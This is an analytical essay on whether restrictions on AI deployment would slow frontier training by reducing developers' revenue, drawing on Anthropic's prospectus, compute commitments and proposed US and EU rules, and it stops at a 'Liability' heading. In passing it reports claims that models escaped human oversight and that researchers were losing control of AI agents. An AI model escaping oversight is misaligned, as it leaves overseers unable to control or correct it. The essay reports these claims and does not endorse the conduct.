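# Restricting AI deployment to slow frontier training by cutting its revenue

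## What is the proposal, and how is it supposed to work?

A deployment restriction limits who may use an AI system, for what, or on what conditions, but leaves the developer free to train whatever it likes. Governments have long put similar conditions on medicines and cars, mostly to protect users. Some people who worry about the pace of AI development also want to use these restrictions to slow it. Training the most capable models costs a great deal of money, which companies raise from customers and from investors who expect more customers later. A law that kept AI out of hospitals, or stopped AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from spending a user's money, might therefore leave less money for training the next model, slowing progress even if no developer had agreed to stop.

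### How developers train, run and sell a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips feed the model text and other data, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

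The final training run uses only a small part of the computing behind a new model. Developers also use computing for experiments with new methods, data generation, and failed runs. Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts the final run at about 10% of the total. His figure is based on an estimate for one developer in one year, with some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese companies, so the true share could be quite different today. Research compute is the total, including the final run. A developer that runs short of money can therefore choose whether to cut back on experiments or on the final run.

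Running a finished model is called inference, and it uses computing power for every answer. External inference serves customers, while internal inference serves the developer's own staff, who use models to write code and run experiments. Customers pay a subscription, or they connect their own software to the model and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Revenue left over after the cost of serving them can fund research. Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, usually without paying the developer.

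Developers also have to arrange their computing well in advance. They sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, often whether or not they use it.

### The chain from a rule to slower progress

The proposal depends on six steps, and something has to hold at each of them.

1. A government limits some use of AI. People must have wanted to use AI in that way, and the government must be able to catch those who carry on regardless.
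2. Developers sell less than they otherwise would have. This fails if customers move to uses that the rule permits. It also fails if a developer was short of inference capacity to begin with, because it can sell the freed capacity to the next customer in the queue. Customers who switch to a free open-weight model do cost the developer a sale, even though the use goes on.
3. Investors come to expect lower profits. They have to believe that the rule will last and that it covers the markets they were counting on. A rule that only large companies can afford to follow might even raise those companies' expected profits.
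4. Less capital reaches developers. The chain breaks here if substitute funding arrives, meaning money from investors, parent companies or governments that replaces the lost sales.
5. Developers buy less research compute and hire fewer researchers. They could cut marketing or free services instead. A developer with large compute commitments must pay for its chips anyway, and may turn them from customers to research.
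6. Progress slows. The experiments that developers give up must be ones that would have improved the models, and cheaper chips, better algorithms or rival companies must not make up the difference. Researchers often measure the combined input as effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithms that achieve more with the same number of operations.

Restricting deployment can reduce a developer's current revenue, its expected future revenue, or both. A developer can spend current revenue on research without having to persuade investors. Expected revenue matters because investors provide money now in return for a share of profits that may arrive years later. A bill that looks likely to pass can lower those expectations before it reduces any sales. A ban that everybody expects the courts to strike down reduces sales for a while but doesn't drive investors away.

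*[Idea to reduce investment in large training runs]*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that OpenAI was losing money every year and repeatedly needed more from investors to keep doing large runs. Investors would provide it only if they expected OpenAI to charge more than its computing cost. OpenAI could do that if its models were uniquely good, or if customers found it a nuisance to rewrite their software for a competitor. The post proposes free software, rather than a law, to make it easy to swap one company's model for another's, so that developers have to compete on price and their margins shrink. It concedes that this might speed up the adoption of AI a little. So in principle investment could fall while use rises, and a restriction that cuts use without affecting margins or long-term prospects might do much less than its supporters hope.

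Some investors may be backing AI firms for reasons other than ordinary sales. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, described by the University of Chicago, firms see enormous value in being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. An investor who shares this view would tolerate years of poor sales. Only a restriction that seemed likely to be in force, and to apply, when AGI arrived would deter them.

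Even when every step holds to some degree, the effect can shrink on the way. Let *s* be the percentage fall in sales, and *b* the percentage by which research budgets fall for each one percent of lost sales if nobody steps in. Let *f* be the fraction of the gap that substitute funding fills. The last quantity, *e*, is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a one percent change in another: here, the change in the speed of progress that follows a change in research spending. Progress then slows by roughly

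*s* × *b* × (1 − *f*) × *e* percent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sales fall by 30%, research budgets would fall in proportion without new investment (*b* = 1), investors replace half of the loss, and the elasticity is 0.5. Research budgets then fall by 15% and progress slows by 7.5%, so twelve months of progress takes about thirteen. If investors replace the whole loss, progress doesn't slow. The formula treats these quantities as independent, which they probably aren't. A harsher rule, for example, may scare off investors who would have covered a smaller loss. But the formula does show why agreeing on the direction of the effect tells us little about its size.

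### Where the idea came from

Much of the public discussion goes back to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay published on 22 December 2022 in which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked why people who feared AI so rarely considered slowing it down. She counted a general decline in AI funding as one form of slowing. Her list of possible measures included persuading funders to stop and regulating the production and trade of computing hardware, but not limiting sales of AI. She also disputed the assumption that no finite economic disincentive matters against the economic incentives for AI, which would defeat the revenue argument if it were true. She thought people overrated such incentives, and gave the example of penicillin. Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although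 bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example makes it plausible that ordinary obstacles can delay a valuable technology. But penicillin was a neglected idea, so it provides little evidence about frontier AI, which investors are already competing to fund.

The revenue argument appeared a day later, in the comments on Hartree's *Katja Grace: Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), a post that shared the essay on the EA Forum. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, complained that Grace used "slowing down AI" to cover very different things, including restraint on deployment. He wanted to reserve the term for reducing the rate at which the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. Seo Sanghyeon replied that restraining deployment would reduce that rate "via reduced funding". He asked whether Brundage doubted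 that restraint reduces funding, doubted that reduced funding slows improvement, or rejected the argument for some other reason.

Brundage replied on Christmas Day with three reasons for doubt. The first was that falling computing costs had been an important driver of AI progress, and historically they owed little to sales of the most powerful AI systems. Costs had fallen because of general progress in semiconductors, investment related to video games, and more modest AI products such as machine translation. This challenges Seo's second step, since cheaper chips could keep progress going on a smaller budget. Brundage added that this might be changing as data centres brought in more of the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue. Calero, writing in 2026, thinks that years of restrictions on AI research could reduce demand for chips enough to slow hardware progress too, because chip makers improve through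 practice and large volumes. He is not confident about this, but if he is right, Brundage's point about hardware is somewhat weaker.

Brundage also doubted that funding depended much on deployment. DeepMind had been valuable to its parent company, Google, through products that were not cutting-edge, such as speech synthesis, and some people described it as a long-term investment that did not need immediate revenue. This substitute-funding objection has held up better. Its strength depends on who owns the developer and how long the owner is willing to wait for revenue.

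His remaining point was that restraint comes in degrees. A company can deploy a system more or less safely, and he thought companies could show much more restraint without stopping deployment or suffering serious harm. In his view, the shortage at the time was of good safety ideas and people to carry them out. This is a little beside the point as an answer to Seo, because such restraint costs developers almost nothing. But it does show a limit of the proposal, since a safety rule that developers can follow cheaply and without losing customers cannot slow them by cutting their revenue.

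Other writers proposed slowing AI through regulation. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* (2022), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called for deliberately burdensome rules. Its author wanted a government committee to approve each new deployment of essentially any state-of-the-art model, and an onerous ethics review for academic papers on AI. The precedents were zoning laws and the rules that had held back American aerospace. These measures would work through delay and paperwork, with lost revenue at most a by-product. A year later the same author judged the post to have been emotional and not very careful, and preferred to require that new systems be reasonably interpretable and pass safety tests. The author hoped that a hard cap on the computing used in a training run would eventually follow, falling over time to offset better algorithms. Such a cap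 would restrict training rather than deployment.

In 2023 a writer on the EA Forum proposed weakening the profit motive directly. Governments could tax companies' AI profits, perhaps at 80% or more, or make advanced models hard to use in commercial products, for instance by having the Federal Trade Commission require proof that each use met strict safety criteria. The writer hoped this would bring much of the safety benefit of a moratorium with fewer downsides for society. The proposal would not restrict non-profit research, and the writer suggested spending the tax revenue on safety work. The writer acknowledged that a slower roll-out would probably make later advances reach the economy more suddenly, and that one country acting alone would not end the race elsewhere.

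In June 2026, Calero rejected a flat tax on tokens as a defence against catastrophic misuse or misalignment (models acting on goals their developers never intended), because those dangers come mainly from more capable models and much less from more widely used ones. He granted in a footnote that revenue, investment and research feed one another, so a tax that reduces revenue indirectly slows progress. He still preferred limits on research compute, which act on capabilities more directly. The concession carries some weight because he was arguing for a different policy. Like Seo's comment three and a half years earlier, the footnote gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

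### Why it appeals, and which rules count

The people most drawn to this route tend to want stronger measures but doubt they can get them. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, would like an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but he expects lighter rules to be easier to pass in the meantime. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, think people can only delay superintelligence, not prevent it, and propose a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Restrictions on sales appeal to people in this position for practical reasons. Legislators already know how to tax a product or license its use, and an inspector can check what a hospital has bought more easily than what a developer is computing. Nobody has to decide in advance how large a training run is too dangerous.

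If a government caps training runs, chips and algorithms may keep improving. This creates a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power and methods that allow a sudden jump once the cap is lifted. In theory, a lasting shortage of money would leave a smaller overhang because it would also limit chip purchases.

Lost revenue is not an obvious reason to support light regulation, even among people who want AI slowed. Dickens lists four ways in which weak rules might reduce the risk of extinction, such as exposing frightening behaviour by AI systems and preparing politicians for stronger laws, but cutting developers' revenue is not one of them. He does mention slower technological progress, but as a downside, because society would get fewer of AI's benefits along the way.

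Most rules that might reduce AI sales are meant to do something other than slow AI. A health regulator that demands clinical evidence for a diagnostic system wants to protect patients, and a legislature that limits automated hiring wants to protect applicants. Even the deployment tax that Calero does recommend, which would rise with a system's capability, is meant to slow job losses. These rules belong in the analysis alongside any written to slow AI, because the proposal depends only on a rule's effect on revenue, not its purpose. But developers can usually regain sales by complying. Once the diagnostic system passes its trial, the developer can sell it, perhaps to more hospitals than before because doctors now trust it. To keep money away from training, a rule must keep reducing sales however well the products perform, and that is much harder to defend as consumer protection.

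The burdensome-regulation post proposed getting around this difficulty by campaigning on bias and lost jobs, when the real goal was delay. Some readers objected that this tactic would make AI safety a partisan issue, reward companies for looking safe, and make the original worry harder to raise openly.

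## Who pays for frontier training now?

Frontier developers get most of their money from customers and from investors, who include the cloud companies and chip makers that supply their computing. They also borrow, and some draw on a parent company with other businesses. The mix varies widely between developers, and Anthropic's has changed within a year.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the easiest company to study because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, amended it in November, and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Press accounts of its finances disagree partly because some use the October version and others the amendments.

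### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operating costs, which include research, training and serving customers, were $693 million higher than that. Its operations still produced $3.9 billion in cash, which is possible because some costs, such as paying staff partly in shares, use no cash. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss came from a $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic had to record this charge, without spending cash, because its shares had become more valuable.

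Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its operations still produced $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

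In 2026, customers are paying for roughly everything Anthropic does, including training. As recently as the last quarter of 2025, it earned only 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, and investors covered the rest (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). But the early losses were small by today's standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If that is right, Anthropic has spent only about $10 billion more in its whole history than its customers have paid it.

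Employees also finance some of the work by taking shares instead of cash. Share awards and charitable contributions account for the $2.3 billion gap between the first-half operating loss and the $1.6 billion "adjusted" profit that Anthropic reports. People accept shares as pay because they expect the company to be worth more later, so part of the current wage bill depends on expected future sales.

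The revenue could disappear quickly. Sacra reports that about 79% of it came from customers who pay for what they use, and the rest from subscriptions. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of it. At the end of September Anthropic had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue, which is less than one quarter's sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's fixed obligations to its suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. A ban on some use of Claude would therefore reduce income almost at once.

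However, a company can lose less money than it loses in revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. When Anthropic loses such a sale, it no longer has that cost. Counting the full price also makes its revenue look larger than that of a company that counts only its own share.

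### How much of the computing is research?

The revenue argument depends more on how much of the computing bill goes toward making better models, which Anthropic's accounts show less clearly. Sacra gives only a total for computing and infrastructure, $9.9 billion in the third quarter and $18.8 billion over nine months, and warns that it includes spending beyond serving customers. Subtracting that total from revenue therefore doesn't give the profit on serving customers.

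Research accounted for at least a fifth or so of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half, by a rough calculation. The trade magazine R&D World puts the company's research and development spending at $9.7 billion, out of total operating costs of about $17.0 billion, which leaves $7.2 billion for everything else. Computing cost $8.9 billion, so at least $1.7 billion of it must have been for research, assuming that Anthropic counts all its research computing under research and development. The real share is surely higher, because the $7.2 billion also covered sales staff, lawyers and the cloud companies' commissions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a better source for the split. It proposes compute allocation as one of three things that the public should be able to track, and includes a snapshot of the company's own.

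### Money from investors and suppliers

Customers may cover the present costs, but Anthropic raised about $213 billion from investors in 2026, more than thirty times the cash that its operations produced in the first nine months of the year. It raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received another $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale alongside it, before fees.

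The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC. All of them make chips or sell computing, so Anthropic is likely to spend some of their $26.0 billion on chips and computing from them. A supplier could lose money on the shares and still gain from the orders, but a fall in AI sales would reduce both its orders and the value of its Anthropic shares.

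Suppliers also finance Anthropic outside its funding rounds. When it rents computing power from a company such as Microsoft, that company buys the chips and other equipment, which Tully puts at around 80% of a data centre's cost, and recovers the money through years of fees. This is why Anthropic itself spent just $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half. It now plans to buy some of the chips itself and install them in dedicated centres that others operate, which should be cheaper in the long run but will require Anthropic to provide much more of the money upfront.

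Debt has played a smaller role so far. Besides the convertible notes, which Mowshowitz regards as effectively shares, Anthropic had access to a $14.8 billion credit line at the end of September.

Financing for frontier training is plentiful now because investors expect sales to keep growing. A serious restriction on deployment would threaten that expectation, though how far investors would change their minds is a separate question. Taking away only a little money might change nothing. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a newsletter article for the research group Epoch AI, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. If so, something else is holding developers back, and a small loss of revenue might not slow them further.

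### Why expected revenue limits what a developer can reserve

Data centres take a year or two to build, so a developer has to decide how much capacity to reserve long before it knows how many customers it will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this risk early in 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached a rate of roughly $10 billion a year. If he assumed two more years of the same growth, he could reserve $1 trillion of computing a year from the end of 2027. But he said the company would then unavoidably go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion, if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He preferred to plan for hundreds of billions and accept that demand might exceed what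 Anthropic could serve.

Patel asked, in effect, why a company that expected such powerful AI so soon didn't put everything into research. Amodei's answer is close to the revenue argument for deployment restrictions. A developer that used all its computing for training would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's computing. If it used all its computing to serve customers, its model would soon be outdated. He expected developers to split their computing between the two, and used an even split as an illustration. He also thought that research had diminishing returns, so a company already spending $50 billion a year on it might do better to spend another $20 billion elsewhere in the business.

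In his example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of the computing serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and half goes to research, so the developer makes a profit of $50 billion. The developer chooses the total in advance, but the split depends on demand. If demand is lower than expected, the developer has more computing for research but makes less profit or a loss. If demand is higher, research gets less computing and profits rise. A restriction imposed after the contracts were signed would have the same effect as overestimating demand. The developer would have spare computing for a while, but less money to reserve capacity for later years.

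Amodei was defending himself against the suggestion that Anthropic bought too little computing, so he had a reason to stress the risks of buying too much. Later events only partly fit his account. Demand did exceed the forecast. Sacra estimates that revenue had reached a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October. But Anthropic rented more computing at short notice rather than simply letting customers displace research and keeping the profit, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A developer with plenty of money can avoid choosing between customers and research by buying more computing for both.

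Anthropic has also become more willing to reserve computing capacity. In an earlier interview that Fortune (2026) cited in June, Amodei said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, since one makes money and the other costs money. By November, Anthropic had committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

Published totals for these compute commitments vary widely, mostly because they count different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest of the October figures. Tully totals seven large contracts at $630 billion, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel, and Mowshowitz arrives at roughly $800 billion. The first amendment to the prospectus replaced these estimates with an official total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, including some signed after September. A second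 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

Tully's 70% applies only to the seven contracts, not to the larger total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a firmer minimum. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. But it pays only as they deliver that capacity, so a delayed data centre also delays payment.

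### How long would the cash last?

If a rule had halved Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and its costs had stayed the same, it would have lost $5.8 billion that quarter, or about $23 billion a year at that rate. It had about $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the time, enough to cover the loss for a little over five years.

Anthropic now has more money to cover lost revenue. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion. (Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion includes the credit line, which Anthropic could borrow from.) The November share sales bring the total to about $249 billion, ignoring fees and whatever it has earned or spent since. Losing half of its revenue, at the third quarter's rate, would cost Anthropic $34 billion a year, so the money would last for about seven years. This slightly overstates the damage, because Anthropic would save the cloud companies'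 commissions on the lost sales and was already taking in more cash than it spent.

On this calculation, only a severe and very long-lasting restriction would stop Anthropic from training, but the calculation assumes the company stays at its late-2026 size. Anthropic has signed contracts sized for a much larger company. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $27 billion a quarter, nearly three times its third-quarter computing bill. The table below compares those commitments with Anthropic's cash in hand and its sales from October 2026 to December 2030 under four hypothetical sales paths. The assumed 50% growth rate is modest compared with Anthropic's recent growth.

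| Sales after September 2026 | Total sales to end of 2030 | Sales plus cash | Left after compute commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 50% a year | $810 billion | $1,059 billion | $607 billion |
| Halve, then grow 50% a year | $405 billion | $654 billion | $203 billion |
| Stay at the third-quarter level | $288 billion | $538 billion | $86 billion |
| Halve and stay there | $144 billion | $394 billion | −$58 billion |

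The money left in the last column has to cover everything except computing. Those other costs came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding donation charges. At that rate, they would total about $96 billion by the end of 2030. Some of that is paid in shares, so the cash cost would be lower.

If sales halve and stay there, Anthropic can't meet its commitments even if it stops paying its staff. It also falls roughly $10 billion short if it keeps every customer but never grows. It does much better if it loses half its sales at once and then returns to rapid growth. A rule that closed off future markets could therefore do more damage than one that cut a large part of current sales, even though only the latter would show up in the next quarter's results.

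These figures are rough. Growing sales would require more computing than Anthropic has reserved, so the first two rows are too generous. In the last two, Anthropic could resell spare capacity, renegotiate with suppliers or raise more money, although buyers for spare capacity might be hard to find if the same rule had reduced demand across the industry. The effects would not be sudden, because only $70.7 billion is due in the first year and Anthropic could pay all of it from its cash even if it sold nothing.

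### Developers with other sources of money

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, depended much more on investors in 2025 than Anthropic does now. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. Revenue from customers covered less than two fifths of costs. Losing half of that revenue would have added $6.5 billion to an operating loss of $20.9 billion, leaving investors to cover a gap about a third larger. That would have been painful, but OpenAI already depended on investors to cover the first $20.9 billion.

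Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, three times the rate a year earlier. Like Calero, they see revenue, computing and better AI as reinforcing one another. OpenAI has also made very large computing plans based on expected sales. In September, before Anthropic had published its own total, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put those plans at $750 billion, compared with $517 billion for Anthropic.

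Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It puts the growth in OpenAI's computing spending at threefold a year. At these rates, one year's revenue can pay for the next year's computing only if sales grow as fast. Anthropic's sales have done so far, but their growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

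By contrast, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, have major businesses outside AI. Google and Meta each bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising, and can train models with money that restrictions on selling AI would not directly reduce. Google also designs its own AI chips. SpaceX has rocket and satellite businesses, and it raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). These companies might still choose to stop paying for training if AI earned less, even if they could afford to continue.

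Even these companies earn something from other developers' AI sales. Google competes with Anthropic for customers, but it also owns part of the company, hosts Claude and sells it through its cloud service. SpaceX also supplies Anthropic with computing, according to Tully. A restriction that hurt Anthropic might therefore also reduce the money available to these two rivals, though Google's loss would be small compared with its advertising income.

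### What depends on today's sales, and what on tomorrow's

Anthropic's current sales pay for staff, serving customers, and current research and training. They also pay for extra computing at short notice, which would probably be cut first if revenue fell, because it is expensive and the contracts are short. Research looks safer. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this would make many other cuts before it reduced training, and with about $249 billion in hand, Anthropic could afford to wait.

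Anthropic cannot pay for all of its computing for 2028 and later with revenue from current customers or the cash it has now, so it needs either continued growth or investors who still expect that growth. OpenAI relied on expected sales even for the training it did in 2025. Google and Meta can pay for both current training and future computing with advertising revenue, and AI revenue mainly affects how much their managers think is worth spending.

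Lost sales would therefore take time to affect training runs. A developer facing a restriction in 2027 would still have the data centres it had reserved in 2025 and 2026, and would still have to pay for many of them. It would probably first forgo contracts it had not yet signed, for capacity that would have opened a year or two later.

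## Which restrictions would cut revenue, and by how much?

A rule reduces a developer's revenue by the share of sales that it covers, minus whatever the developer wins back:

net loss = exposed share × (1 − share recovered).

If a ban covers uses that bring in 10% of a developer's revenue, and the developer recovers half of that money by selling something else, it loses 5% of its revenue. This net loss is the *s* in the earlier formula for how much progress slows.

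### What customers use AI for

Programming is the largest use for which anyone has published reasonable figures. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications, as Aigazine reports. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* gives Menlo's breakdown of spending on applications that individual departments buy. Coding tools took $4 billion, or 55% of this spending, compared with $730 million for IT operations, $660 million for marketing and $630 million for customer success.

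These figures are a year old, and the market is much larger now. They also measure what customers pay for finished products, and the maker of a coding tool passes only part of that money to the developer of the model inside it. Menlo leaves out models that businesses run through cloud services such as Amazon's, and AI features inside older software.

Anthropic's own dependence on coding is harder to measure. Claude Code, its programming agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest cause of the company's growth. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts total revenue that month at an annual rate of $14 billion, which would make Claude Code's share about 18%. Coding as a whole must account for more than that, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their programming tools. The same newsletter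 reports that Claude Code reached 50% to 60% of revenue in the spring, but names no source.

Anthropic depends much less on consumers than OpenAI does. Subscriptions supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and many of them belong to businesses or programmers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of revenue over the previous twelve months, while some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. A law to protect teenagers from chatbots would therefore leave most of Anthropic's revenue unaffected. It would probably affect OpenAI more, since ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users.

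Office work outside programming involves many people but does not yet bring in much AI revenue. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Claude through a company account and doesn't write code, according to Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

### Bans in a sector or profession

Laws already limit who may practise many professions, so a legislature can ban AI from a profession by adding a clause about software. Illinois did this for psychotherapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. State officials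 said it would protect patients from unqualified products and protect therapists' jobs.

The Illinois law would have almost no effect on a frontier developer's revenue. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so even if therapy brought in 2% of a developer's American revenue (an invented figure that is probably too high), the law would put less than 0.1% of that revenue at risk. People in Illinois can also still discuss their troubles with a general chatbot that isn't marketed as a therapist.

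A national ban on a larger activity would cut revenue more, though perhaps by less than expected. Customer success and marketing each accounted for under 2% of Menlo's $37 billion total. Coding is the only activity large enough for a ban to hurt AI developers badly, but it has no licensing board and no patients who need protection.

Sacra lists finance, law and healthcare administration among the markets Anthropic hopes to expand into, with tasks such as reviewing contracts and appealing rejected insurance claims. Banning AI from these sectors would cut little of this year's revenue but a good deal of the expected growth.

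Bans that broad may be hard to pass. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers proposals to stop developers from supplying AI for military use or workplace surveillance, and doubts that restrictions on whole categories of customer would gain much support. He is cautious about new regulation in general and prefers to apply existing law to particular applications. The narrow bans he finds more reasonable would also reduce developers' revenue the least.

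### Safety rules and approval before release

A safety rule allows a developer to sell a model only if the model or the developer meets certain conditions. The regulator may check these conditions after the model goes on sale, or may make the developer wait for permission before selling it.

The European Union mostly checks models after their release. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Because the limit is based on the previous year's revenue, the fine is small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could be at most about $138 million, which is less than it earned in an average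 day in the third quarter of that year. Withdrawal is a more serious threat, since it would stop all European sales of the model.

US Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice, but considers a rival proposal stronger still, the SAFE AI Act. That bill would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Department block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is only a discussion draft, and one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

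Supporters of these rules want to prevent disasters. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published in September, Schiff wrote that researchers were losing control of AI agents and that Congress had already failed to regulate social media. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition asked for binding standards set by the government and cited incidents over the summer in which models had escaped human oversight. Neither Schiff nor the coalition argued that approval would slow AI by costing developers money.

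Requiring approval before release might cut revenue, because developers would sell each new model later. If every release came three months late and all of a developer's growth came from new models, its revenue would always be what it would otherwise have been three months earlier. At Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate, its revenue at any given time would be about 32% lower, and at a more ordinary 50% a year it would be about 10% lower. These figures are upper limits. The real loss would be smaller, since the old models stay on sale and new customers keep finding uses for them. Developers could also shorten the delay by starting the review before they finish the model.

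How much revenue a delay would cut depends largely on whether competitors have to wait too. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's new one impressed them. A delay that affected only one developer would send its customers to competitors, and the industry as a whole might lose almost nothing. If every developer had to wait, customers would have no better model to switch to, and most would probably keep paying for what they had.

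Approval can also increase sales. Rijo notes that the prospectus warns of confident but false answers, which are one reason businesses hesitate to hand work to Claude. Lorica thinks credible independent assessments could help companies choose between models and insurers judge the risk. In the formula, the share recovered can exceed 100%. If a rule covers 20% of sales and trust in the approved product brings back 120% of that amount, revenue rises by 4%.

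A federal law could also help developers by replacing state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. Such a bill might reopen markets that states had closed. The two December proposals and a third, the FRONTIER Act, leave stronger state laws in place.

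*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and puts business interests ahead of safety. If this is right, Anthropic expects strict approval rules to cost it money. But a company could also object to such rules because they are unpredictable, even if it expected them to cost little on average.

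Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act as a way to reduce revenue is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although its emergency powers would begin almost at once. If Anthropic somehow kept up its third-quarter growth for that long, its revenue would be ten times as large by then.

### Liability

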